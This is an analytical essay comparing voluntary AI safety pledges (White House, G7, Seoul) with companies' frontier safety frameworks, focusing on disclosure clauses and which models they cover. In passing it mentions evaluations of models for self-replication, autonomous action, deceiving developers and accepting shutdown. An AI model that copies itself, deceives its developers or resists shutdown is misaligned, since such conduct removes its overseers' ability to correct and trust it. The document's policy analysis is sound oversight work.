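When the UK government announced the Seoul commitments, it said they built on the American ones and on the Hiroshima code of conduct. The connection was planned from the start, since the White House had promised in its July 2023 document to work with allies on an international code.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued that code in October 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds advanced AI. It does not list companies that have accepted it.

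The third action in the G7 code closely follows the White House reporting pledge. It has nearly the same heading, says organisations should publish reports on "all new significant releases" of advanced systems, and uses the same phrase about limitations "that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The G7 added human rights risks to the list of what reports should contain. It also asked organisations to keep the reports up to date and clear enough for users to understand, which the White House pledge did not require. But the code introduces the list of contents with "for example", which makes each item easier to omit.

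Two other G7 actions anticipate parts of the Seoul text. Under one, organisations should "disclose AI governance and risk management policies", which is broader and vaguer than the Seoul duty to publish a safety framework. Under the other, they should safeguard intellectual property when they share information about risks and incidents. The White House reporting pledge doesn't mention such commercial interests.

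*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the British paper from the same month, is even closer to the transparency outcome. It recommends that companies tell governments and other AI companies "how, if at all, third parties are involved" in managing risks, and paragraph VIII uses the same construction. It also advises companies to publish a limited version of their safety information and give governments the complete version, as in paragraph VII.

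The Seoul exception is stricter than the British government's paper in one respect. The paper advised companies to remove all commercially sensitive information from public reports. It allowed publication in the public interest only for information that was dangerous to release, which a company could still publish if that would help enough to reduce the model's risks. In Seoul, the companies accepted that they must sometimes publish commercially sensitive information too if the benefit to society is large enough, though they kept the power to decide when it is.

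The British paper also helps show how much the pledges changed. It attributed six of its nine processes to the July 2023 commitments and noted that some leading developers had already published model cards with a number of recent major releases. The Seoul text therefore accurately described what some companies did when it called model reporting a current best practice. The promises to account for outsiders' involvement and give reasons for changes required more of these companies. In the British paper, information about third parties was mainly to be shared with governments and other developers.

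### Which models each pledge covers

The Seoul definition of frontier AI also comes almost word for word from the British paper. The definition covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in" the most advanced ones. Its boundary differs from the one in either White House version.

Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on an agreed index of overall ability, and three companies other than its maker each release a new model. Alder scores 85, and its maker's previous best scored 78. Birch scores 80, and its maker's previous best scored 70. Cedar scores 60, and its maker's previous best scored 50. In the table, "current" means as of the day of release.

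| Model | Position | In scope under the July 2023 text? | In scope under the September 2023 text? | In scope under the Seoul text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Beats the industry's best | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch | Equals the industry's best | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | Beats only its maker's last model | No | Yes | No |

Birch shows the main weakness of the July wording. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out within days that the commitments would not apply to a new system that only matched GPT-4, then the most capable available. Such a system could do as much harm as GPT-4, and the Seoul definition would include it.

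Only the September text from the White House covers Cedar. Under the Seoul definition, a company so far behind the leaders may have no frontier models, so it could argue that it has nothing to report under paragraph VII. It would still have promised to publish a safety framework by the summit.

The September text is narrower than the Seoul one in another case. If the company that made the market's best model, which scored 80, released a second model with the same score, the new model would not surpass the company's own best. It would fall outside both White House versions but within the Seoul definition.

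Real models have no agreed score. One might equal the leaders at programming and trail them at everything else, and the Seoul text doesn't specify how many capabilities a model has to match. It is also unclear whether "the most advanced models" means the single best model or a leading group, which could determine whether a model that scored 77 is covered. The British paper referred to "today's" most advanced models. The Seoul text omits "today's" and gives no date for the comparison, so it is unclear whether a model stays in scope after competitors overtake it.

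The two pledges also differ in the types of model they cover. An image generator better than DALL-E 2 could fall within the July 2023 White House text but would probably fall outside the Seoul commitments, which apply only to general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

Unlike the White House pledge, the Seoul commitments also cover models that a company doesn't release, because signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and be open about how they do it. Still, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* calls the lack of specific language on internal deployment, where a company uses its own models to develop AI, regrettable. The text doesn't define "deploy", so a company could claim that internal use doesn't count. It would still be committed to describing any risk assessment it made before or during training, unless the exception to disclosure applied.

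## Comparing the first safety frameworks with the White House pledge

Three of the July 2023 signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each published a safety framework within ten months of signing. A framework contains a company's rules for itself, so if the White House reporting pledge shaped these documents, its eight items should appear in their disclosure clauses. A company can still keep the pledge without mentioning it in a framework, because the pledge covers only reports on models.

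### How to read a disclosure clause

A reader has to find out who must publish, what they must publish and when, how firmly the company has committed itself, and what it may withhold. The reader can then compare each of these with the White House checklist.

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "publicly share evaluation results after model deployment where possible". Some results would appear in the first model card and others after a delay, if the delay served "a broad safety interest". Anthropic has to publish the results themselves, so just stating that it ran tests wouldn't be enough. The results are due after deployment, with no deadline. The clause is firm because it belongs to a list that Anthropic introduces as commitments.

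The weak part of Anthropic's clause is the exception "where possible", which is undefined, so a trade secret or a contract with a customer might count as a reason not to publish. The White House exception covers only findings that would be irresponsible to disclose. Both the clause and the pledge cover safety evaluations, but the clause gives the company more room to withhold them.

The verb in a clause shows how firmly it binds a company. "Will" and "commit" are firmer than "aim to" or "expect to", and "may" and "explore" hardly bind the company at all. A qualifier can weaken even a firm verb. In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind says it "will publish substantive revisions as appropriate", but the company decides what is appropriate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve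 frameworks they examined used such phrases even for major decisions like pausing development. They accept that this may be pragmatic while the technology is uncertain, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

Two paragraphs in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* don't count towards the White House checklist because they cover reports to people other than the public. In the October 2024 revision, under the heading "Transparency", Anthropic promises its own staff summaries of internal reports. Its promise to the public comes in a later section. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic reported quarterly on how it was carrying out the policy to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on changes.

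Definitions elsewhere in a framework can also narrow a clause. In 2024, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its Capability Reports, which record its tests for dangerous abilities and its conclusions. It writes a report only after a full assessment, which a model normally needs only if it is "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. That means at least four times the effective compute, a measure combining computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements after training. Suppose Anthropic released a model with three times the effective compute of the last one it had fully assessed, four months after that assessment. Unless the executive in charge of the policy ordered an assessment anyway, Anthropic would have no new report to summarise. It would still be committed to publishing a model card if the model was significant and new.

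The main clauses in the first three developers' frameworks compare as follows.

| Clause | What the company will disclose | When | How firmly | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: model cards | Capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses of significant new models | No date | Commitment | None |
| Anthropic, 2023: evaluation results | Results of its evaluations | After deployment, sometimes with a delay | Commitment | "Where possible" |
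| Anthropic, 2024: public disclosures | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards, and plans for future ones | Summaries on deployment, updates to plans about every 6 to 12 months | "Will" for the disclosures, "anticipate" for the interval between updates | Sensitive details |
| OpenAI, 2023: risk levels | Its current assessment of each category of risk | Regular updates | "Will", but with no explicit promise to publish | None |
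| Google DeepMind, 2024: revisions | New versions of the framework | No date | "Will", weakened by "as appropriate" | None |

### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's model card clause comes closest to the White House pledge. The four subjects it lists cover about half the checklist. The clause leaves out societal risks and doesn't mention red-teaming results by name.

The clause is stronger than the pledge in two respects. The White House text lists what a report "should" include, whereas Anthropic committed to cards that describe all four subjects. The clause also applies to "significant new models" regardless of how they compare with other models, so a significant Anthropic model that trailed GPT-4 would need a card under the policy, although the July 2023 pledge wouldn't cover it.

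In the policy, Anthropic published five sample tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously, with prompts and pass marks. It withheld its first work on testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but offered to share as much of it as was useful and safe with parties facing similar decisions about deployment. The White House exception would permit withholding the misuse work if publishing it could have helped an attacker.

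The October 2024 revision kept the model card clause almost word for word. It replaced the promise to share evaluation results with a longer one that is stronger in most respects. Anthropic now promised to release its summaries when it deploys a model, whereas the White House pledge set no deadline. It also promised to publish its plans for future tests and safeguards, and to periodically release information about internal reports of possible violations of its own policy.

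The change allows less disclosure, since a summary can leave out some of the results. The new exception, for "sensitive details", is also vague. Anthropic's one example is its list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that worry it, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry group. A safety-minded reader would accept that example, but the clause doesn't rule out withholding details because they are commercially sensitive. Because the exception covers only details, Anthropic would find it hard to use it to withhold a whole summary.

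The revision also commits Anthropic to hiring a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic didn't promise to publish the findings, so the review could make the company more careful even if the public learns nothing from it.

The 2024 text leaves it slightly unclear whether more dangerous future models would need a model card. It places the model card clause in the "ASL-2 Standard", the set of safeguards that applied to all of Anthropic's models at the time. The 2023 text stated that the stricter ASL-3 safeguards came on top of the ASL-2 ones, so ASL-3 models would still need a card. The 2024 text doesn't repeat this. A reader would still expect the stricter standard to include the duties of the looser one, and Anthropic would have trouble arguing that the policy let it stop publishing cards for its most dangerous models.

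### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 contains no explicit promise to publish anything about a model. It comes closest when it describes its risk scorecard as a section of the framework in which OpenAI "will indicate our current assessments". Because the framework is public, keeping that section up to date would make the assessments public. However, the scorecard OpenAI published was a template with invented scores.

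The rest of the document describes disclosure inside the company. OpenAI planned a monthly report for an internal safety group, its leadership and its board, and promised to make reports and decisions "visible to the BoD and within OpenAI". It also planned independent audits to check that it was reporting its test results accurately, but didn't say who would receive those results.

The framework lists system cards among the safety processes that OpenAI "already has" in place, but it doesn't commit the company to keep publishing them. OpenAI's duty to publish a report on its next major model came only from the White House pledge.

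Google DeepMind promised even less. It committed to publishing only revisions to the framework, and said only that it was "exploring" policies on alerting outside bodies when a model reached one of its warning thresholds. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and had not yet put it into practice, so it had little to report on in May 2024. It also described the framework as a complement to Google's existing safety practices, so the lack of a disclosure clause is not evidence that Google intended to stop publishing model reports.

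Magic, which builds coding models, promised little for a different reason. METR groups its policy with those of companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model and put off intensive testing until their models came close to the frontier. Once a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it.

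Such an addition would show readers of the policy what Magic meant to test for, but not the results. Magic also promised to test any model that beat the coding frontier before releasing it publicly, but that promise did not include publishing the evaluations.

### The frameworks against the checklist

In the table below, "at" means the company promised roughly what the pledge asks for on that item. "Above" means it promised more, "below" means it promised only part of it or allowed itself a wider exception, and "silent" means it did not promise to publish anything on the subject. The table omits Magic because it never made the pledge.

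| Item | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2024 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | At | At | Silent | Silent |
| Limitations | At | At | Silent | Silent |
| Appropriate uses | At | At | Silent | Silent |
| Inappropriate uses | Below | Below | Silent | Silent |
| Safety evaluations | Below | Above | Below | Silent |
| Societal risks | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
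| Results of adversarial testing | Below | Below | Silent | Silent |
| Red-teaming and safety procedures | Below | At | Below | Below |

Some of these marks are debatable, including those for inappropriate uses. Anthropic committed to maintaining and enforcing a usage policy, but did not explicitly commit to publishing it. The policy must restrict severe harms "at a minimum", but need not restrict others. A reader who counts any public usage policy as a report of inappropriate uses would raise both marks to "at".

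The 2024 policy is rated "above" for safety evaluations because a Capability Report must include an argument for its conclusion as well as test results, and a summary of the report should reflect that argument. Someone more concerned about the undefined exception for sensitive details could reasonably rate the policy "at".

The marks for adversarial testing depend on how dangerous the model is. Under the 2024 policy, when a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic writes a Safeguards Report that includes the evidence from red-teaming. None of its models needed those safeguards when the policy took effect, so the clause did not yet add any red-teaming results to those Anthropic chose to put in a model card.

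Each of the four documents discloses how the company plans to test for severe risks, and Anthropic's first version sets a budget of roughly $1,000 for each attempt at a task. The pledge, however, calls for companies to report what they did with a particular model, and only the 2024 policy includes a commitment to do so.

### What the frameworks leave out and what they add

In their first frameworks, no developer promised to discuss fairness or bias. The frameworks deal with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic described its framework as complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and toxicity. OpenAI used a similar damage threshold and listed bias and hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as subjects of its wider safety work.

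OpenAI did include one clearly social risk, persuasion. It planned to grade its models on this partly because a very persuasive model could affect elections. But a job applicant could not learn from a "medium" grade for persuasion whether a model that screens applications treats women fairly, which is the kind of effect the pledge mentions.

The frameworks mostly leave out ordinary weaknesses for the same reason. A model that gets drug doses wrong or invents legal cases may be unsuitable for hospitals and courts without coming near a catastrophic threshold. The White House pledge requires a company to report such a limitation if it is significant. Among the frameworks, only Anthropic's would lead to its disclosure, through the model card. Someone who read a company's framework as its full disclosure policy would therefore underestimate what the company had pledged to disclose.

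The frameworks also give readers a standard for interpreting test results, while the pledge requires developers to report results but not to set a threshold for judging them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set the warning threshold at half of the tasks, which means three of the five sample tasks. If a model card reported two passes, a reader could see that the model was below the threshold but close to it.

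A threshold doesn't show how much danger lies beyond it. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance by the think tank IAPS, objected that such a threshold is hard to translate into a level of risk to society. It suggested thresholds stated as absolute risks, such as a 0.01-percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. Such a figure would be more informative, but a company would find it much harder to show that it had calculated the figure correctly.

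Anthropic's 2024 policy goes furthest by covering the decision to release a model. It requires the company to compile the findings, make a case that the model is far enough from each threshold, and recommend whether to deploy it. The chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy then decide. A published summary of that case would let outsiders see why the company thought the model safe enough, an explanation the White House pledge does not require.

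### Disclosure before July 2023

Judging whether the pledge influenced these clauses requires knowing what companies published before it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that developers would publish with each trained model. It would describe the model's intended uses, how well it worked for different groups of people, the data behind it, and ethical concerns. Intended uses, limitations and fairness were thus familiar subjects four years before the pledge.

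OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described how more than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, and it included examples of the output they got. It covered invented facts, bias, disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity. It also reported a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, run by the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of the group that became METR.

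That card was published four months before the White House checklist and would have satisfied most of it. The White House didn't call in the chief executives until May 2023, so the negotiations can't explain the card. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 is weaker evidence because it appeared in July 2023, shortly before the announcement, when the companies had already been working on the text.

The pledge also did not require companies to disclose details of a model's training data, size or design. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to describe the training data, but the leading companies had begun to withhold this information. OpenAI declined to give details of GPT-4's data, size or design, citing competition and safety. If the White House had set out to change what the leading developers disclosed, training data would have been an obvious place to start. The omission fits better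 with a pledge modeled on their existing reports.

### What the companies wrote about their sources

Anthropic referred to its White House commitments more than the others did. The first version of its policy mentions them in five places, all concerning safeguards for its existing models. The passages on dangerous future capabilities, which were the new part of the policy, don't mention them. In two of the five places, Anthropic lists model cards among the measures that overlapped with the commitments. This overlap doesn't show that the commitments led to the model cards, which the same policy described as a current best practice.

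The 2024 version is more precise about how the policy relates to the commitments. Anthropic wrote that it designed the policy "in the spirit of" METR's work and of emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It then added that the policy "also helps satisfy" the White House and Seoul commitments. The word "also" suggests that meeting the commitments was a benefit of the policy rather than the reason for it, although the American proposals may have shared some ideas with the commitments.

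OpenAI said its framework helped meet the July 2023 commitments, but the framework included no explicit disclosure clause. The commitments may have influenced the framework, but not through the reporting pledge. In an account of how it was keeping its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still described the framework in terms of risk scores and the teams that manage them.

The red-teaming commitment is a more likely link between the pledge and OpenAI's framework. It covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and self-replication, all of which appear in OpenAI's risk categories. But OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for each of these, so it could have taken the categories from its own experience.

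Google DeepMind's first framework doesn't mention the White House, although Google had signed its pledge. The first footnote cites METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government's paper on safety processes, and in the acknowledgements Google DeepMind thanks METR for its expertise. The later *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 still cites all four.

### Existing practice, METR and copying

The wording of Anthropic's model card clause is the best evidence that the pledge shaped a framework. The clause applies to "significant new models", and two months earlier the White House had asked for reports on "new significant model public releases". The 2019 proposal for model cards did not limit them to significant models. The clause's list of what a model card should contain also begins with capabilities and limitations, as the pledge's heading does.

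Yet Anthropic dropped the pledge's comparison with the industry frontier and left out the contents that would have changed a typical model card most, such as red-teaming results and a discussion of societal risks. If it had written the clause to carry out the pledge, it would probably have included at least those contents. The clause reads more like a description of the cards Anthropic already published, using a phrase that was in circulation.

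METR's work, which Anthropic named as its inspiration, explains much more of the frameworks as a whole than the White House pledge does. METR published its account of responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic released its policy, so METR's influence on that policy must have come through direct collaboration. The two had worked together to test a Claude model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI linked to METR's account in December, when it praised other organisations for publishing such policies.

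The companies also seem to have learned from one another, or from the same advisers, about when to test. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. OpenAI chose to test after any increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). According to METR, Naver later also combined a three-month cycle with a sixfold increase. Nothing in the White House commitments suggests these intervals.

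OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not adopt Anthropic's clauses on publishing model cards and evaluation results, although these were already available when the two companies wrote their frameworks. METR found in August 2024 that all three policies expressed an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. A company can set up these mechanisms without making their findings public.

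OpenAI and Google may have seen no need for a disclosure clause because they had already promised the White House to report on their models. If so, the pledge could have influenced their model reports without any sign of it in their frameworks, and could even have discouraged them from writing a second promise. The frameworks don't show whether this happened, but they do show that, of the three developers, only Anthropic made model reports a rule of its own. OpenAI or Google could have released a major model without a report and not broken its first framework, and critics would have had to rely on the pledge.

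## Comparing frameworks written for the Seoul deadline

Thirteen of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had no detailed framework when they promised to publish one by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Seven of them produced a framework or a draft in time, two published documents of another kind, and four published nothing.

### Who published by the Paris summit

Naver published first, in June 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon followed in February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI had only a draft, and METR (2025) still listed it as a draft in March. The finished version is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

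The four companies that joined in February 2025 had almost no time to write a framework before the summit. Magic already had a policy, and Nvidia had one by the time METR updated its analysis in March. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's running list of what signatories have published, includes the other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, among the companies without a framework.

| What the company published | Signatories |
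|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework between the Seoul and Paris summits | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A framework by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| A draft by the Paris summit and a final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

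Six of the twenty signatories have no framework, or eight if IBM's and Samsung's documents don't count as frameworks. In March 2025 METR noted that both companies had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. According to METR's running list, IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

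The Seoul text calls for a framework "focused on severe risks", and IBM's summary doesn't meet that requirement. Samsung's document is at least a safety framework, but software that runs on a phone is rarely among the most capable. Eight is the better count for anyone using the pledge as a baseline, though seven is defensible.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. METR also counts 12, but its total covers every company with a framework, including Magic and Naver, whose documents date from 2024.

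Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index grades AI developers and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks.

In a statement to the news site Axios, Mistral argued that the index penalises open-source developers (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral releases its model weights, so its customers decide what safety controls to add, and outsiders can examine the models. This is a reasonable point about how to grade safety, but it doesn't excuse Mistral's missing framework. The Seoul commitments have no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework while it too was releasing its models' weights.

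Zhipu has made separate safety commitments in China. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu among the signatories, but a pledge to test models is not a published account of thresholds and safeguards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework of this kind for other developers to adopt, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks.

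### The Midas Project's tracker

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of its promise. It also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its written policy and, where there was evidence, for how well the company had carried it out.

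Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every component. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited several developers with covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously or deceive their developers.

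At least four of the ten companies that The Midas Project marked as failing must have published a framework or draft that it judged incomplete, because only six of the original signatories had neither, even counting IBM and Samsung. The Midas Project's tracker measured compliance more strictly than METR's list, which only records whether a document exists.

The Seoul text calls for thresholds and, in the extreme case, a commitment not to develop or deploy a model at all, but some published frameworks fall short of this. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison of the twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. It found conditions for halting development in all but those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

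The missing capability thresholds aren't necessarily a breach, because signatories may define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk or deployment setting. Cohere has the weakest case for compliance, because METR found neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting development or deployment in Cohere's framework. METR also noted that Cohere and Nvidia concentrate on risks in particular fields of use rather than only on catastrophes. That approach may suit their products, but it is a poor fit for a pledge about severe risks.

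### What Microsoft and Amazon promised the public

Microsoft and Amazon both turned paragraph VII, the Seoul duty to report on implementation, into a promise about individual models.

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) states that information about a model's capabilities and limitations, the relevant evaluations and the model's risk classification "will be shared publicly". The classification is a score of low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous capability that Microsoft tracks. Publishing it would show how close a model had come to a threshold, which paragraph VII covers. Microsoft set no date for publication.

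Microsoft promises to take care to avoid "information hazards" and to "protect commercially sensitive information". These are the two grounds for withholding information in paragraph VII, but Microsoft doesn't mention weighing them against the benefit to society. Still, the clause is about taking care when sharing information and doesn't reserve a right to withhold it, so it would hardly excuse publishing nothing.

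The clause also covers fewer models than it seems to. Microsoft classifies a model's risk only after a deeper capability assessment, which it reserves for models that show "frontier capabilities" in an initial screening. In 2025 it defined these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most such abilities. The Seoul commitments also cover models that match the frontier, so a Microsoft model that only equalled the best on the market could fall within the pledge and never receive a classification for the company to publish.

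Another passage in Microsoft's framework covers much of the White House checklist. One of Microsoft's examples of a safety measure is documentation of a model's capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses, with a summary of evaluation results and safeguards. The documentation also identifies remaining risks, "for example relating to bias or discrimination". In their frameworks, none of the first three developers promised to discuss bias. But Microsoft wrote this passage for companies that build products on its models, and it doesn't explicitly promise to publish the documentation.

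Amazon made a shorter promise in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. When it launches a frontier model, it will publish "information about the frontier model evaluation for safety and security". It plans to put this in model documentation such as service cards.

Amazon's clause is stronger than Microsoft's on timing because it ties publication to the launch, and it has no exception. Neither the White House pledge nor paragraph VII sets any such date. The phrase "information about" is weak because Amazon could satisfy it by describing its tests without giving the results, which wouldn't be enough for the White House pledge.

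The rest of Amazon's reporting is internal. If a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team tells the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leaders then review the safeguards and decide whether to launch. Amazon doesn't promise to tell the public when a model exceeds a threshold, although that is probably the most important thing an outsider could learn from its tests.

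Amazon disclosed more than its clause requires at least once. In a separate report on its Nova Premier model, Amazon gave what it called the first "system-card-style disclosure" of the model's performance against the framework's thresholds. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and combines automated benchmarks with evaluations by people. Amazon linked the report to commitments announced at the Paris summit, although the framework cites Seoul.

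### The other six frameworks

Meta, Cohere, G42, Naver, xAI and Nvidia promised the public less, or promised it less firmly.

Cohere comes closest to Microsoft and Amazon. It describes the model documentation it publishes, which covers capabilities, evaluation results and limitations. Cohere is describing its practice rather than making a commitment about future models, but a reader could fairly hold the company to it. Meta's 2025 framework describes using model cards and research papers to share relevant information about how the company develops and evaluates models, but does not specify what information is relevant.

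xAI's framework is full of weak verbs. It outlines thresholds and procedures that the company ["may utilize"](METR) to manage risk.

In its passage on transparency, xAI likewise lists benchmark results and reviews of its own compliance among the things it may publish, and keeps the right to redact them to protect safety, national security or its intellectual property. Saying that it "may" publish them doesn't commit xAI to publishing anything, so the passage doesn't fulfil paragraph VII.

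G42 promised to publish copies of its framework without sensitive details and to share more detail with the government of the United Arab Emirates, where it is based. This fits the Seoul provision on giving withheld details to a home government better than it fits the main duty to inform the public. Naver and Nvidia mostly describe internal arrangements. At Naver, a working group decides which risks to take to the board, and at Nvidia, risk teams can intervene in development and launch decisions.

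| Company | What its 2025 framework (Naver: 2024) offers the public | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Each assessed model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and risk classification | "Will", with care over hazards and commercial secrets |
| Amazon | Information about safety and security evaluations at launch | "Will", with no exception |
| Cohere | Model documentation, including evaluation results | Description of current practice |
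| Meta | Relevant information in model cards and papers | General intention |
| xAI | Compliance reviews and benchmark results | "May", with redactions |
| G42 | The framework, without sensitive details | "Will" |
| Naver | Mainly a description of internal reporting | No clear promise about models |
| Nvidia | Mainly a description of internal governance | No clear promise about models |

A company with a weak clause can still comply with paragraph VII by publishing the information elsewhere, such as through the G7 code of conduct's reporting scheme, which began in February 2025. Companies answer questions on subjects including risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive answers by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had submitted none.

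The frameworks include even less of the information covered by paragraph VIII, under which companies explain whether outsiders help to assess risks, judge whether the framework is adequate and check that the company follows it. Amazon covers risk assessment by naming specialist firms and academics as red-teamers. It also thanks METR for feedback on the framework, but this only partly covers the second point, because feedback on a draft isn't a judgment that the final version is adequate. Amazon doesn't explain whether any outsider checks its compliance.

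Microsoft's 2025 version has the same gap. Outside experts take part in evaluations "as appropriate", and the company checks compliance through internal audit and board oversight. Even internal checks are uncommon. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors. They concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

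### How the disclosure clauses have changed

OpenAI made the largest advance. Its first framework contained no explicit promise to publish anything about a model. In the second version, dated 15 April 2025, it promised to publish the results of its testing under the framework for major deployments, including the scope of the tests and its reasons for deploying the model. If a model passes the "High" threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information to protect safety or its intellectual property.

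This is close to what paragraph VII requires, although OpenAI decides which deployments are major and, like Microsoft, doesn't promise to weigh commercial secrecy against the public interest. OpenAI has been less forthcoming about governments, telling the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents or dangerous capabilities. The Seoul commitments don't strictly require such a rule, because they call for sharing withheld details only "as appropriate".

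The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February and September, contain no promise of public reports on its models. If a model reached a critical threshold and posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public, the company would aim to inform the appropriate governments. That is firmer than its 2024 statement that it was "exploring" policies on alerting outside bodies, but it adds no disclosure to the public.

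Google nevertheless publishes model reports, which its framework does not require. The 2024 version did not require them either. In the February version, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, a condition that the Seoul text does not contain. The Future of Life Institute highlights improvements in the April 2026 version, 3.1, but these concern manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment rather than publication.

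Anthropic introduced regular risk reports in its 2026 revisions. Under version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, it publishes one every three to six months. Each report discusses the risks of the company's systems and how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying them. The reports suit paragraph VII well because they cover what the company did and don't depend on a release. They suit the White House pledge less well because Anthropic had promised in 2024 to summarize its findings when it deployed a model, and a periodic report could appear months later, so a reader checking a particular model would still need its model card.

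In its second framework, dated 7 April 2026, Meta makes a new kind of promise: it will publish a "model spec" describing how it intends each frontier model to behave, including whether the model should accept being shut down. Meta also promises to report, in what it calls preparedness reports, how well each model follows its spec. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, it had found no detailed spec for Meta's current model, Muse Spark.

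Meta also plans to outline each frontier model's expected capabilities, intended uses and computing needs. Belfield suggested companies could publish much the same information before training. But Meta describes the outline as part of its risk assessment, so it may remain internal.

The second version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) keeps the promise of public information about each model and adds two more. Microsoft will disclose how qualified third parties take part in its evaluations, "where applicable", and will publish all material revisions within 30 days of adopting them. In 2025 it promised to publish updates only "where appropriate". The third-party clause resembles paragraph VIII but still covers only risk assessment. "Where applicable" also lets Microsoft say nothing if it used no outsiders, whereas paragraph VIII requires it to disclose that.

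| Developer and revision | Public disclosure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Rose | Test results and reasons for major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Held | An aim to inform governments, but no promise of public model reports |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Rose | Third-party involvement and a deadline for publishing revisions |
| Meta, April 2026 | Rose | Model specs and results on how well models follow them |
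| Anthropic, 2026 | Rose overall | Regular risk reports, not tied to releases |

Most of these clauses became stronger, but some promises about conduct were weakened. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause conditional on competitors' actions. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share those concerns, but the changes are in the companies' own documents.

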